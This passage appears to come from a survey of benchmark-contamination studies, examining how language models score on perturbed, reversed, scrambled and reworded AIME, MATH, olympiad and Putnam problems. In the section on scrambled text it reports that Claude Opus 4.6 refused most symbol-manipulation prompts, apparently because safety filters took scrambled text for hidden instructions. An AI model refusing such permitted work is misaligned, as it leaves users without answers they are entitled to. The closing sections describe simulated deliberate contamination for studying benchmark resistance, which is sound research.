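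The labels also depend on judgement. A reader who has the original solution will notice every resemblance to it, including those due to the similarity of the two problems. A stronger test would use new pairs in which the easier problem had never been published. If models dropped the condition about order just as often in these pairs, memory of the original could not be the reason.

The second piece of evidence is a count of wrong answers that equal the original's answer:

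| Model | Wrong on simple variants | Of these, original answer | Wrong on hard variants | Of these, original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 14 | 0 | 60 | 9 (15%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 25 | 2 (8%) | 61 | 10 (16%) |
| o1-preview | 34 | 1 (3%) | 77 | 5 (6%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 116 | 6 (5%) | 171 | 13 (8%) |
| All 18 models | 2,438 | 110 (5%) | 3,309 | 215 (6%) |

Such answers are uncommon, and across all the models they are only slightly more common on hard variants than on simple ones. Even if o1-mini had recalled all nine from memory, they would explain about 3 of its 15.8 points. Huang and colleagues also compared the full replies and found only one case, from the small model Gemma 2 9B, of the same reply to the original and the variant. They conclude that models give these answers more often because they overlook or misunderstand the changed condition than because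 they recite training text.

For the third test, Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution into the prompt. This helped nearly every model on simple variants, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. On hard variants the effect was mixed. With the example, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had failed without it but failed 24 it had solved, so its score stayed at 78.5%. They attribute the gains to useful knowledge from the original solution and the losses to models being misled by it.

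Some of these changes would have happened even if the same prompt had been used twice, because in the repeated runs described above, the same models solved the same problems in only 50% and 75% of attempts. The study doesn't measure how many. The net effect is more informative, and it doesn't fit the idea that models blindly copy the original method. When shown the original solution, 12 of the 18 models did better on hard variants, three did the same and three did worse. The original solution also helped more than a random example from the same subject for every model tested except MetaMath-13B.

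Models sometimes carry over a condition or goal that no longer applies, as the worked examples show. It remains uncertain how much of the 15 or so points this explains, and whether it comes from memory or inattention.

### Later models

MATH itself can no longer separate the best models. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for 500 of the unaltered problems, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4%, Grok 4 at 96.2% and GPT-5 at 96.0%, and no longer accepts new models. The hard variants still left room for improvement in 2026, at least for small models. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured 93.9% on the simple variants and 73.9% on the hard ones for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on a laptop. These scores are close to o1-mini's, though the 20-point gap between the two sets is, if anything, slightly wider.

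Zhang and colleagues then trained the model against itself. In one role it wrote plausible but misleading hints for a problem, and in the other it had to solve the problem despite them. Its scores rose to 97.4% on simple variants and 79.1% on hard ones, narrowing the difference only from 20.0 points to 18.3. These gains may reflect a general improvement in mathematics rather than better resistance to being misled by resemblance, because the training also raised the model's average on seven ordinary benchmarks by 10.2 points, including a rise from 56.8% to 70.8% on AIME 2026.

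*RIDE* (2025) provides results for larger models on a different set of problems, which it rewrote specifically to make them harder. It estimates difficulty with a statistical method from educational testing. Across 23 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, the mean relative drop was 21.7%, and proprietary models generally lost less. Some of the larger relative drops rest on very few problems. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 80% drop was a fall from 16.67% to 3.33%, which would correspond to five correct answers out of 30 and then one. Because the rewriting is meant to add difficulty, these drops are even weaker evidence of memorization than those on MATH-Perturb's hard variants.

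### Running a problem backwards

Another way to change the solution is to swap what the problem gives with what it asks for. This doesn't have to make the problem harder. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, automated the procedure. A program hides one number in the question, adds the original answer as a known fact, and asks for the hidden number. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrites the result as a natural problem. The small problem about the largest product would become:

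> Positive integers x and y have a fixed sum. The largest possible value of xy is 25. What is the sum?

The answer is 10. A solver has to run the usual argument in reverse and rule out an odd sum, which cannot give 25.

The new answer is known in advance, but the new question can still be faulty. Many reversed problems have several solutions, and some reveal the hidden number. One rejected draft hid the 3 in a seating problem about "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas", but a reader could recover it by counting the names. Gemini 3 Flash therefore also checks each draft, which passes only if the model finds no such leaks, determines that the problem has a single answer, and arrives at the hidden number. Otherwise, the program tries again. This produced usable reversals for all 100 selected MATH problems, and for 28 of the 30 problems from each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

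Zhao and colleagues tested 20 models with downloadable weights and averaged the scores of ten replies to each question. The table shows the score on the original problems first, then the score on the reversed ones.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.0% → 75.5% | 25.0% → 26.8% | 16.4% → 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 69.0% → 74.2% | 56.8% → 37.5% | 41.8% → 28.9% |
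| Qwen3-32B | 62.2% → 64.5% | 40.0% → 31.8% | 32.1% → 22.9% |
| Nemotron-32B | 54.4% → 47.8% | 32.5% → 21.1% | 20.0% → 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.4% → 54.1% | 8.2% → 4.3% | 1.1% → 23.2% |
| Mean of all 20 | 55.7% → 55.9% | 20.9% → 18.3% | 14.1% → 22.7% |

On MATH the average hardly changed, although every problem now called for a different line of reasoning. Hard perturbations lowered the average by 20 points, and the contrast suggests that much of that drop comes from added difficulty. The comparison is loose, because the models and problems differ, and reversal can also make a problem much easier. In the floor-function problem above, hiding the 2 on the right-hand side and giving n = 5 leaves only a substitution: ⌊25/4⌋ − ⌊5/2⌋² = 6 − 4 = 2. The checker adds to this bias, because a reversed problem is kept only if Gemini 3 Flash can solve it, while the originals faced no such filter.

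On AIME 2025, 14 of the 20 models did better on the reversed set, probably because its problems are easier. Zhao and colleagues suggest low starting scores and the small number of problems as reasons. The two reversed sets evidently differ in difficulty, since Llama 3.1 70B lost 4 points on one and gained 22 on the other, even though Meta gives its training data cutoff as December 2023, before both contests. This result is evidence against attributing the contrast with AIME 2024 to memory of the older contest, which has had more time to leak.

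The reply limits of 4,096 tokens for each MATH problem and 8,192 for each AIME problem are also a concern, because reasoning models such as Nemotron and Qwen3 often write more than that. Nemotron-32B scored 54.4% on the original MATH problems, while the far smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 64.9%. This would be hard to explain if Nemotron had finished its replies. If reversed AIME problems take more tokens to solve, the limit alone could cause some of the losses in the table.

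Average accuracy on MATH held steady, but results on many individual problems changed. Going by the majority of the ten replies, models on average solved the original but failed the edited version for 13.5% of the problems, and they must have gained about as many. Models from the same family tended to lose the same problems. The number of problems that both models in a pair lost, divided by the number that at least one of them lost, averaged 0.38 within families and 0.18 across them. Zhao and colleagues argue that difficulty alone would make all models fail on similar problems, and they name shared training data as one possible reason for the pattern within families. Shared habits of writing long or short replies would have a similar effect under a strict length limit.

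Zhao and colleagues also looked for replies that gave the original answer to the reversed question, which they call *answer anchoring*. In one example, a model correctly derived −1, rejected this because a number of feet can't be negative, and gave the original answer, 20, after a nonsensical calculation. Across all models, 2.9% of the replies to reversed MATH problems matched the original answer, compared with 1.1% for AIME 2024 and 0.4% for AIME 2025. They see this as consistent with older problems being better known.

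This measure can mistake copying for memorization because the reversed question states the original answer. A model that can't work out the reversed problem may copy 20 from the text without having memorized anything. Coincidental matches are also more likely on MATH, where many answers are small whole numbers, than on the AIME. Anchoring has little effect on the scores, since it accounts for only 1.5% of the cases in which a model solved the original MATH problem and failed its reversal, and about 1% on the AIME. The AIME failures were concentrated on reversed problems that most other models also failed, so Zhao and colleagues attribute them mainly to difficulty. They call their evidence for memorization suggestive rather than conclusive.

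## Altered AIME and olympiad problems on the strongest models

The strongest models solve nearly every AIME problem as published. Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026), in *RIEMANN-BENCH*, note that OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, reached 99.5% on AIME 2025 when it could run Python code. The best Putnam results are also near perfect. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 contest, and AxiomProver wrote computer-checked proofs for all 12 problems of the 2025 contest, eight of them before the contest ended.

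Scores this high no longer distinguish strong models, but scores on altered problems might. With average scoring, leading models have mostly lost 0 to 7 points on altered AIME and olympiad problems. The main exception is the 14-point mean drop that Cheng and colleagues measured on AIME 2024. Most of the much larger reported drops come from strict scoring, refusals to answer or single selected problems.

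### Eleven lotteries from one

For VAR-MATH, Yao and colleagues took 40 AMC problems from 2023 and the 30 AIME problems from each of 2024 and 2025. They replaced numbers with variables by hand and worked out a formula for each answer. In one of the AIME 2024 problems, Jen picks four different numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four at random. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers come up and the grand prize if all four do. The probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize, is m/n in lowest terms, and the task is to find m + n.

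Only one draw matches all four of Jen's numbers. Another 4 · 6 = 24 draws match three of them, and 6 · 15 = 90 match two. That makes 115 winning draws, so the probability is 1/115 and the answer is 116. If the numbers run from 1 to N, the same count gives

> m + n = (3N − 11)(N − 4) + 2

In VAR-MATH, N can be any whole number from 10 to 20. For N = 15, the formula gives 376.

However, the printed template wrongly writes the set of numbers as {1, 2, 3, …, 9, N}, which becomes {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 15} for N = 15. Read literally, this set still has ten members, so the answer is still 116. A model may guess the intended meaning, but if the test used this wording, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

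Some conversions change the problem less than they seem to. In an AIME 2025 problem about the area of a triangle, most of the work is finding the height, which is 24 in every version, and only the base changes. Of the eleven AMC conversions that Yao and colleagues print in a table, three have the same answer whatever the numbers are, so a model that remembers the answer still gets them right. Another asks for the value of a function at 2023, which factors as 7 · 17², but two of the five replacement values are prime, which makes the calculation much shorter.

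Six AIME 2024 problems and five AIME 2025 problems had no numbers that Yao and colleagues could vary. The test seems to include these problems unchanged, because its question counts match five versions of every other problem plus one of each of these (24 · 5 + 6 = 126 for 2024 and 25 · 5 + 5 = 130 for 2025). If so, a fifth of the 2024 problems can't contribute to a drop under average scoring, and the drop on the other 24 is about a quarter larger than the published figure.

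### Small models trained by reinforcement learning

Yao and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Other researchers had found that some models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random, so it was unclear what the models learned from the training.

According to the abstract, small models trained this way had average relative drops of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These figures use strict scoring. They are also averages over six models, one of which, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, is a base model without the reinforcement learning. It had the largest or second-largest relative drop on each contest. The five models that did have the training give these averages:

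| Contest | Relative drop, strict | Relative drop, average scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 38.5% | 10.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.6% | 14.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.4% | 10.3% |

Most of the main reported effect therefore comes from inconsistency between versions. The results are also poor evidence that reinforcement learning makes models depend on particular numbers. On AMC 2023 with average scoring, the untrained Qwen2.5-MATH-7B fell from 36.9% to 22.7%, a relative drop more than twice that of any of the five trained models.

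Yao and colleagues attribute the base model's drop to memorized patterns. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found separate evidence of memorization in the Qwen2.5 family by giving models the first part of problems from MATH-500 and comparing their continuations with the original text. It counted only close matches on problems that models from other families typically couldn't complete. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced such matches for 9.8% of the problems after seeing 40% of the text, and for 12.0% after seeing 80%. The five models from outside the Qwen2.5 family stayed between 0.2% and 3.4%. This result makes Yao and colleagues' explanation more plausible, although the test covers MATH rather than the AMC and detects memory of a question, not of its answer.

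Among the trained models, Oat-Zero-7B's results look most like memorization. Its score fell from 34.0% to 22.3% on AIME 2024 under average scoring, but only from 9.2% to 8.4% on AIME 2025. However, 9.2% is fewer than three problems out of 30, so the AIME 2025 score had little room to fall.

### Four strong models from early 2025

The study's four strongest models solved every AMC 2023 original. They solved 98.2% to 99.8% of the variants under average scoring, and 93.4% to 98.8% of the problems under strict scoring, which requires solving all five versions of a problem. Occasional slips account for almost all of the drop under strict scoring. Qwen3-235B, for instance, solved 98.6% of the variants. If its mistakes fell on variants at random, its expected strict score would be 0.986⁵, or 93.2%, which is close to its actual score of 93.6%.

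The AIME was harder for them:

| Model | AIME 2024 originals | Average | Strict | AIME 2025 originals | Average | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.8% | 82.3% | 73.7% | 81.5% | 75.2% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.1% | 80.1% | 69.5% | 82.6% | 75.7% | 61.6% |
| Seed-Thinking 1.6 | 87.5% | 82.7% | 73.4% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 58.8% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 91.8% | 89.0% | 78.1% | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% |

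On AIME 2024, o4-mini tended to miss several versions of the same problem, either because the problem was hard for it or because the conversion was faulty. It solved every version of 78.1% of the problems. If its errors had been spread randomly across the variants, that figure would have been only about 56%.

Under average scoring, the four models lost a mean of 4.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.5 on AIME 2025. Under strict scoring, they lost 13.9 and 20.2. Each model lost more on the newer contest under both rules. Better memory of the older problems should produce the opposite pattern, which is what Cheng and colleagues found.

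The 2.5-point difference under average scoring is less than one problem out of 30, so, like the gap in Cheng and colleagues' data, it could come from one or two conversions that turned out harder. The models' release dates fit poorly with the memory explanation, because any advantage from remembering 2024 problems better than 2025 problems should be larger in earlier models. Yao and colleagues' four models came out within months of the February 2025 contest, while Cheng and colleagues' panel includes models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose developers had more time to collect the 2025 problems.

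However, Cheng and colleagues changed names, stories and wording as well as numbers, so their variants may detect memorization that VAR-MATH misses. The results from the two AIME years alone are inconclusive.

All 16 models did worse on the variants in both years, but the size of the drop varied widely. MiniMax M2 had the largest drop in both years, losing 29.0 points on AIME 2024, twice the panel's mean drop. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place on the 2024 originals to twelfth on the variants.

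### Making old problems harder

Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-5 modify each problem to make it harder, writing up to five candidates and picking the hardest. On the 14 AIME 2024 II problems they used, the mean score of the 16 models fell from 84.9% to 58.6%. Seven models had scored at least 90% on the originals, and the top four were within 1.4 points of each other. On the harder versions, no model exceeded 79%, and the top four were spread over 11.5 points. The modified set is thus a better test of which model is strongest, though it can't show how much of the original scores came from memorization.

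The same procedure made some olympiad problems easier. AMO-Bench has 50 problems, chosen because strong models struggle with them. The panel solved 31.8% of the originals but 44.6% of the modified versions, and 40.2% even of the modified versions picked as hardest. Cheng and colleagues suggest three reasons. The originals were selected for difficulty, so new versions are likely to be closer to average difficulty. A program has to calculate every answer, which favours problems that can be solved by listing cases. And each problem must pass a check in which GPT-5 tells the right answer from nearby wrong ones, which the hardest problems are most likely to fail.

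### Olympiad problems in disguise

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) altered 400 problems from national and international olympiads. People and language models reworded the problems, renamed points, changed numbers, added irrelevant information or rewrote the question in an equivalent form. The altered problems are part of IMO-Bench, which Google DeepMind used while developing the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO.

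One original, from Austria, asks for the maximum of x + y + z for positive numbers with

> 16xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)²

Let S be the sum x + y + z. Since (x + y)(x + z) = xS + yz, which is at least 2√(xyzS), the right-hand side is at least 4xyzS. So S is at most 4, and it equals 4 for a suitable choice of numbers.

The altered version asks for the maximum of a + b + c for a triangle whose sides a, b and c satisfy a²b² = 2(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b). Substituting x = a + b − c, y = b + c − a and z = c + a − b gives the original equation with 32 in place of 16, and the answer becomes 8. To use a memorized solution, a model must first connect the triangle problem to the original. Another altered problem, about families of sets, fixes a variable at 25 and adds an irrelevant set of random integers and an irrelevant function.

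Luong and colleagues tested most of the models in August 2025 and averaged eight runs. For five of them they also report scores on the originals:

| Model | Originals | Altered | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 71.4% | 67.9% | 3.5 |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% | 1.8 |

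The text gives a gap of up to 11.2% for o4-mini, which doesn't match the table, where that model loses 3.5 points overall and at most 6.3 in any one subject. The drops also vary by subject, with the five models losing an average of 4.8 points in algebra but gaining 0.3 in number theory.

These drops are small for problems that have been public for years, especially since some were deliberately made harder. For comparison, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 13 to 15 points on the kernel variants of Putnam problems, many of which were harder than their originals.

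Claude Sonnet 4's result is the most informative. It solved only 23% of the altered problems, so memorized answers could have raised its score on the originals substantially. If every alteration had changed the answer without making the problem harder, the drop of 1.8 points would mean it had memorized answers to only about 2% of the problems. The true share could be higher, because rewording or renaming doesn't change the answer.

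### Scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambles the text of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. The prompt explains the rule for every transformation except a very simple one, which inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. The model has to recover the problem and then solve it. The examples below apply three of the transformations to the small problem about x + y = 10 from the first section.

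*Word reversal* puts the words in the opposite order: "xy. of value possible largest the Find 10. = y + x satisfy y and x integers Positive". *Wrappers* replace ordinary terms with odd labels, so that "integers" might become "3(integers)", and a note in the question gives the meaning of each label. The *vertical snake* writes the text down the first column of a grid, up the second, down the third and so on. With dots for spaces, "Find the largest" becomes:

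```
Fe.t
ihls
ntae
d.rg
```

Golikov and colleagues ran each problem eight times on three commercial models and 16 times on five open-weight models. Averaged over the 13 transformations, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the open-weight models, accuracy fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 53% for Nemotron-7B.

Claude's drop has a different cause from the others. Golikov and colleagues found that it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that Anthropic's safety filters mistake scrambled text for an attempt to hide forbidden instructions, but they did not test this. Their chart combines refusals with other failed answers, so the exact share of refusals is unclear. Refusals are a problem for anyone who needs an answer, but they are not evidence that Claude is weak at mathematics.

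For the other models, the score combines the ability to recover the scrambled text with the ability to solve the problem. Suppose a model solves 90% of AIME problems but recovers only half of the scrambled texts. It would score 45%, a drop of 45 points, even though its mathematical ability is unchanged. Separating the two abilities would require knowing how often each model recovered the text correctly, which the study doesn't report.

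The failures suggest that reading was usually the obstacle. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of AIME 2024 when the text snaked horizontally but only 65% when it snaked vertically, although the problems were the same and the two rules are equally simple. A horizontal snake leaves every other line in normal order, while a vertical one breaks up every word and therefore the tokens that models read. Two transformations that separate neighbouring letters reduced Qwen3's accuracy to 0%, whereas all the models did fairly well on wrappers and similar substitutions.

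Reply length probably contributed too. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on problems laid out around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them. Golikov and colleagues counted any reply that reached the 32,000-token limit as a failure.

In a further experiment, models worked through several unscrambled problems in one prompt, and only the last was scored. The downloadable models did worse on that problem than when it appeared alone. A long stretch of earlier working can therefore lower accuracy even when the text is readable. Unscrambling a problem also takes a lot of working, so it may lower accuracy in the same way.

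The benchmark measures whether a model can carry out a tedious procedure on individual characters and still do the mathematics afterwards, which GPT-5.4 nearly always could. It does not test memory, because a model that recovers the text has the original problem, whose answer is unchanged.

### Old problems with new stories

Ordinary rewording has even less effect on the best models. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, took 130 high-school contest problems, half from MATH and half from the Art of Problem Solving website. They used language models to rewrite each problem four times, changing the story and variable names but keeping the numbers and answer, and checked the new versions by hand.

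Among the 34 models tested, GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, a loss equal to one problem in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 96.1% to 96.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.5 points, and a Claude Sonnet model and a Claude Opus model (the paper doesn't specify the versions) lost 3.3 each. The largest loss was 11.5 points, for a Nemotron model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The Claude models lost accuracy almost entirely on the problems from outside MATH, which were much harder for them. The Sonnet model fell from 55.4% to 49.2% on those problems, but only from 92.3% to 91.9% on the MATH problems. This could be because the model is less consistent on problems near the limit of its ability, but 65 problems per group are too few to be sure.

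The example that Kirtane and colleagues print in full shows that even a rewording can change the answer by accident. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and both earn money for each dog. The ratio of Denali's pay to Nate's would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. This gives

> (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x)

and the nonzero solution is x = 5.

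In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same whether she acquired 4y more first editions or Bob gave her y of his signed copies. Alice would still have 16 first editions after receiving signed copies, so the second ratio should be 16/(12 − y). The answer is then 8, but the answer key has 5.

This matters for the paper's pilot experiment, which gave each model five attempts at one problem. OpenAI's o1-mini was right every time on the original and when only the variable or only the setting changed, but never after a full rewrite. GPT-4o fell from 100% to 20% on the kind of rewrite that the main study later used. The appendix prints the versions of the dog-walking problem directly after these results. If that was the pilot problem, the models may have been marked wrong for reading the new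 question correctly. We can't tell from one faulty example how many of the 520 versions have such errors, but GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's high scores suggest there are few.

### Problems chosen because models fail on them

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition planned for the second half of 2026. Entrants will look inside a model that has solved a problem and predict whether it would also solve altered versions. In an early trial, a method that tracks the model's confidence while it works was right 69% of the time, and one that reads its internal state at the end of the question was right 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

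The organisers need many variants to find out which predictions are correct. They are collecting 180 problems, half of them never published, from the AIME, the Japanese olympiad and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems. Mathematicians write each solution as a chain of steps in code, which calculates the new answer when someone changes the starting numbers.

In the printed example, a circle passes through vertices A and B of a triangle ABC and a point on side AC. The task is to find the length of a segment BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n as the answer. The program computes BE from the three side lengths in five steps, as a decimal, and picks the closest fraction with a denominator below 1,000. But the true denominator can be larger. The sides BC = 100, CA = 120 and AB = 30 meet the program's stated conditions and give BE = 12,500/1,781, so the answer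 should be 14,281. The program would instead pick 6,815/971 and return 7,786. Unless the organisers restrict the numbers further, a model that solves such a variant correctly would be marked wrong.

The proposal lists nine drops in accuracy to show that its variants can mislead strong models. GPT-5.2 dropped from 100% to 60% on this triangle problem after a rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 60% to 30% on another problem with added typing errors. Four of the nine drops are for Qwen3.5 on a single problem. These are selected examples, each from one problem, so they don't show how often such drops occur.

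The proposal doesn't state the number of runs, but all the percentages are multiples of ten, which would fit ten runs per version. If so, GPT-5.2 went from ten correct answers to six, a difference that chance alone would produce about 9% of the time (Fisher's exact test), and Gemini went from six to three, which is well within chance (p = 0.37). Selecting the most striking cases from a larger set makes such differences easier to find. The two largest falls, from 100% to 10%, happened on problems that the organisers had made impossible to solve. They show that Qwen3.5 and the small Qwen3-8B rarely noticed the missing information, not that a harmless change confused them.

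### The newest models

Variant tests from the second half of 2026 are scarce. *Magenta* (2026), a September paper on a system that combines a language model with the proof checker Lean, reworded all 30 problems of AIME 2026. Without the system, the language model K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a drop of one problem, and the smaller K2-Horizon-7B fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, a drop of three. With the system, both models solved all 30 problems in both wordings. The paper notes that changing the numbers, and with them the answers, would be a stronger test for contamination.

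Nobody seems to have published results on altered AIME or olympiad problems for the leading commercial models released since mid-2026. Claude Fable 5, for example, has a perfect score on AIME 2026 but no published score on altered versions of it.

The best evidence that these systems can do more than recall solutions comes from outside the contests. Between October and December 2026, AI systems settled a series of famous open problems. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The models could draw on known methods but had no published solutions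 to recall. However, many of these results came from unreleased models, and a model needs to find a proof only once. OpenAI gave one such model about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that it solved or made some progress on 372. These results don't measure how consistently a model solves five versions of the same contest problem.

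## How well variants resist contamination

A variant reveals memorization only if the model hasn't seen it. Most of the variants in the preceding sections were new when models first attempted them, but many are now on the web, where developers can collect them along with the originals. Functional variants should avoid this problem, because running a variant's program again produces new questions.

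### How many questions a program contains

Srivastava and colleagues argue that their programs have infinitely many snapshots, and that each new one has a "probabilistic guarantee" of not having existed before. The strength of this guarantee depends on the program. If a program can produce N equally likely questions and k of them have leaked, the chance that a new question is one of the leaked ones is k/N. The SIXTEEN program from Functional MATH, which asks about the two E's in a shuffled string of letters, can produce more than 10^19 different strings, so repeats are practically impossible. The lottery problem in VAR-MATH has only 11 versions. If five of them leaked and someone drew five at random from all 11, about two would be repeats on average.

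New text doesn't ensure a new answer either. All the strings in the SIXTEEN program share just 11 answers, one for each length from 6 to 16 letters. A model that has trained on enough snapshots could learn that the answer for nine letters is 7/9 without counting arrangements. The growing-spiral program from Putnam-AXIOM has a different answer for every grid size, but they all come from the formula 5N − 2.

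### What can leak

Four things can end up in training data, and a new snapshot protects against only some of them. The x + y = 10 problem from the first section gives an example of each.

| What leaks | Example | Does a new snapshot protect the test? |
|---|---|---|
| The original and its answer | x + y = 10, answer 25 | Yes, if the answer changes. Not reliably, if only the names or the wording change. |
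| A published snapshot | x + y = 14, answer 49 | Yes, if the program has many other outputs. |
| The generating program | Draw an even S, return S²/4 | Hardly. The program supplies both the formula and unlimited practice. |
| The solution method | "Make them equal" | No. |

The method is the hardest of the four to keep out of training data because it appears in every published solution to a contest problem, in textbooks, and in solutions to similar problems.

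The program is also hard to protect, because a few snapshots can reveal it. Someone who compares the original with versions that have 14, 22 and 36 in place of 10 can see which part varies, notice that the sums are all even, and write the program. Language models can write such programs too. Khan and colleagues had one do so for MATH problems from the originals alone, though many of the printed examples were faulty. A model trained on several snapshots may also learn the pattern without anyone writing it down.

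### Private programs and public ones

The three projects that rewrote MATH and Putnam problems chose different release policies.

| | Functional MATH | Putnam-AXIOM | PutnamGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Snapshots, evaluation code | Originals, variants, generating code | Originals, five variants of each, evaluation code, prompts |
| Private | The programs | Nothing needed to make new variants | The expert solutions that the rewriting starts from |
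| Who can make new questions | Only the company | Anyone who runs the code | Anyone who repeats the procedure with a capable language model |

Srivastava and colleagues' policy of keeping the programs private stops developers from training on them directly, but everyone else depends on the company for new snapshots, and it is unclear whether it has released any since the first three. Outsiders also can't check the private programs for mistakes, which matters because one of the two programs printed in the paper can contradict itself. The seeds are predictable, so anyone who obtained the programs could generate next year's snapshots now.

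Gulati and colleagues expect evaluators to run the public code and produce their own snapshots. Public code lets evaluators test a model on questions that didn't exist when its training ended, and find faults in the programs, but it also lets a developer generate a million practice questions. The 63 renaming programs also keep the old answers in every new snapshot.

Hao and colleagues rely partly on obscure sources to limit contamination. Most Putnam problems from before 2017 came from printed books, and they argue that faithful machine-readable copies of most of the archive never appeared in a standard web crawl. This argument probably understates the exposure. Putnam-AXIOM's public dataset already contained about half of the 1,051 problems, and Gulati and colleagues mention another collection, PutnamBench, with 640 problem statements in ordinary language. The release of PutnamGAP adds the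 rest in a form that is easy to train on.

Their second defence is to write new kernel variants after a model has finished training. Rewriting the whole archive takes under three hours, and Hao and colleagues describe the number of possible rewrites per problem as "bounded but non-trivial". A program is a better source of new variants. Each batch of kernel variants needs new reference solutions from a language model and a new error check, and batches could differ in difficulty, which would make scores from different years hard to compare.

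### Leaking Putnam problems on purpose

Gulati and colleagues simulated a leak to test how well their variants resist contamination. They trained a model until its performance stopped improving, using LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Then they tested it on the 100 original problems that have variants and on the variants.

| | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
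|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 23% | 80% | 57 |
| Variants | 12% | 33% | 21 |

The paper does not name the model or the training data. The model's starting scores match only one of the 21 models in the results table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a small reasoning model listed without its size. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the model memorized the original problems, so the training data was presumably those problems with their solutions.

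The drop from the original problems to the variants widened from 11 points to 47, which would have alerted anyone who compared the two scores. But the model also solved nearly three times as many variants after the leak as before, so the variant score considerably overstated its real ability.

Surprisingly, the variant score didn't rise further. If the model had recognized the 63 renamed problems as easily as the originals, it could have solved about 50 of them (80%) from memory, but it solved only 33 of all 100. The new names and wording must therefore have kept it from using much of what it had memorized. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment with leaked grade-school problems, by contrast, about three-quarters of the gain remained after paraphrasing. Perhaps training to convergence on long, technical solutions ties the memory more closely to the exact text, but one experiment with an unnamed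 model can't settle that.

The source of the 21-point gain is also unclear. The model could have recalled answers that hadn't changed, learned methods from the solutions, or become better at finishing with an answer in the right format. Separate scores for the 37 problems with new constants would show whether the first explanation holds, since recalled answers don't help on those problems. Training a second copy of the model on other Putnam problems would show how much of the gain is unrelated to the leak.

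### Fidelity and resistance

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment of this kind in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, comparing 20 ways of updating a benchmark, mostly by rewording, to protect it from contamination. They argue that a good update should leave an uncontaminated model's results unchanged, and that training on the original benchmark should not change a model's results on the updated one.

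Let M be an uncontaminated model, D the original benchmark and D′ the updated one, and let M* be the same model after training on D. R(M, D) is the list of the model's results, with a 1 for each question it gets right and a 0 for each it gets wrong. H is the share of places in which two such lists differ. Then

> fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))
>
> resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M*, D′))

Suppose there are five questions. The clean model scores 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 on the originals and 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 on the updated versions. One result in five differs, so fidelity is 0.8. After training on the originals, the model scores 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 on the updated versions. Two results differ from the clean model's on the same versions, so resistance is 0.6. Sun and colleagues compare results question by question because two totals can match when a model gains some questions and loses as many others.

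The study used 10 models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, chosen from 14 candidates because they passed three different contamination checks on every benchmark. Each model was then contaminated in two ways. In the *mild* version, it trained once on the test questions mixed with 20,000 unrelated examples, to imitate an accidental leak. In the *intensive* version, it trained three times on the test questions alone, to imitate deliberate cheating by a developer.

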